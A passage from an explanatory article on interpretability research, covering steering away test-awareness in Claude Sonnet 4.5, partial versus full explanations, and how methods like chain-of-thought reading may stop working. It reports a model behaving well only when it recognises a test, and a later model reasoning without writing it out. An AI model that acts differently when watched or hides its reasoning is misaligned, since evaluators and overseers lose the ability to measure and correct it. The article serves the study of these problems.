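Google DeepMind's team supports its position with a case from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with awareness of being tested, and misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. They did not need to know how the model recognised a test or what else it was doing. They had found the best direction by comparing a single pair of prompts, and autoencoders did no better.

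Partial understanding clearly succeeded here, because it showed that the 0% was misleading. The 8% is harder to interpret. The true rate could be higher, because the subtraction removed only part of the awareness, or lower, because the change could have disturbed the model and caused some of the behaviour. Nanda and colleagues call such side effects a core difficulty of this kind of work. Partial tools are well suited to finding a problem that a developer can then confirm in other ways, but much less suited to showing that a model has no such problem, since the problem may lie in the part nobody has explained.

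The sides are closer on this than their statements suggest. Steerling-8B also gives only a partial explanation, but Guide Labs knows in advance which step it covers. An investigator who finds a useful direction in an ordinary model may not know what that direction leaves unexplained. OpenAI's sparse-model researchers and Goodfire still aim to explain a whole network, though OpenAI's would not be the network people use.

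### Tools for models that keep changing

The DeepMind team wants its research to be useful within about ten years, and cares most about the next two to five. This is reasonable if powerful models arrive soon, but a method can stop working in less time than that. The team's list of simple methods to try first includes reading the chain of thought. A year later, Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

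Further training can also degrade an explanation that is built into the model. Training Steerling-8B to follow instructions made one of its four interpretability metrics worse, so a developer would have to check the concepts after every round of training. This check is easier to repeat because the list of concepts stays the same, whereas someone who trains a new autoencoder for each new model may get different latents every time.

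Neurons come with every transformer, so researchers who study them don't have to retrain a second network. But Cammarata's own evidence shows that neurons can become more or less readable when designers change a model for other reasons. Designers changed the old image model to help its deep layers learn better, and those changes also made its last layer readable. A future change made to improve performance could just as easily make neurons harder to read. A company that never intends to redesign its models for interpretability would still need to run the same tests on each new architecture to notice if that happened.
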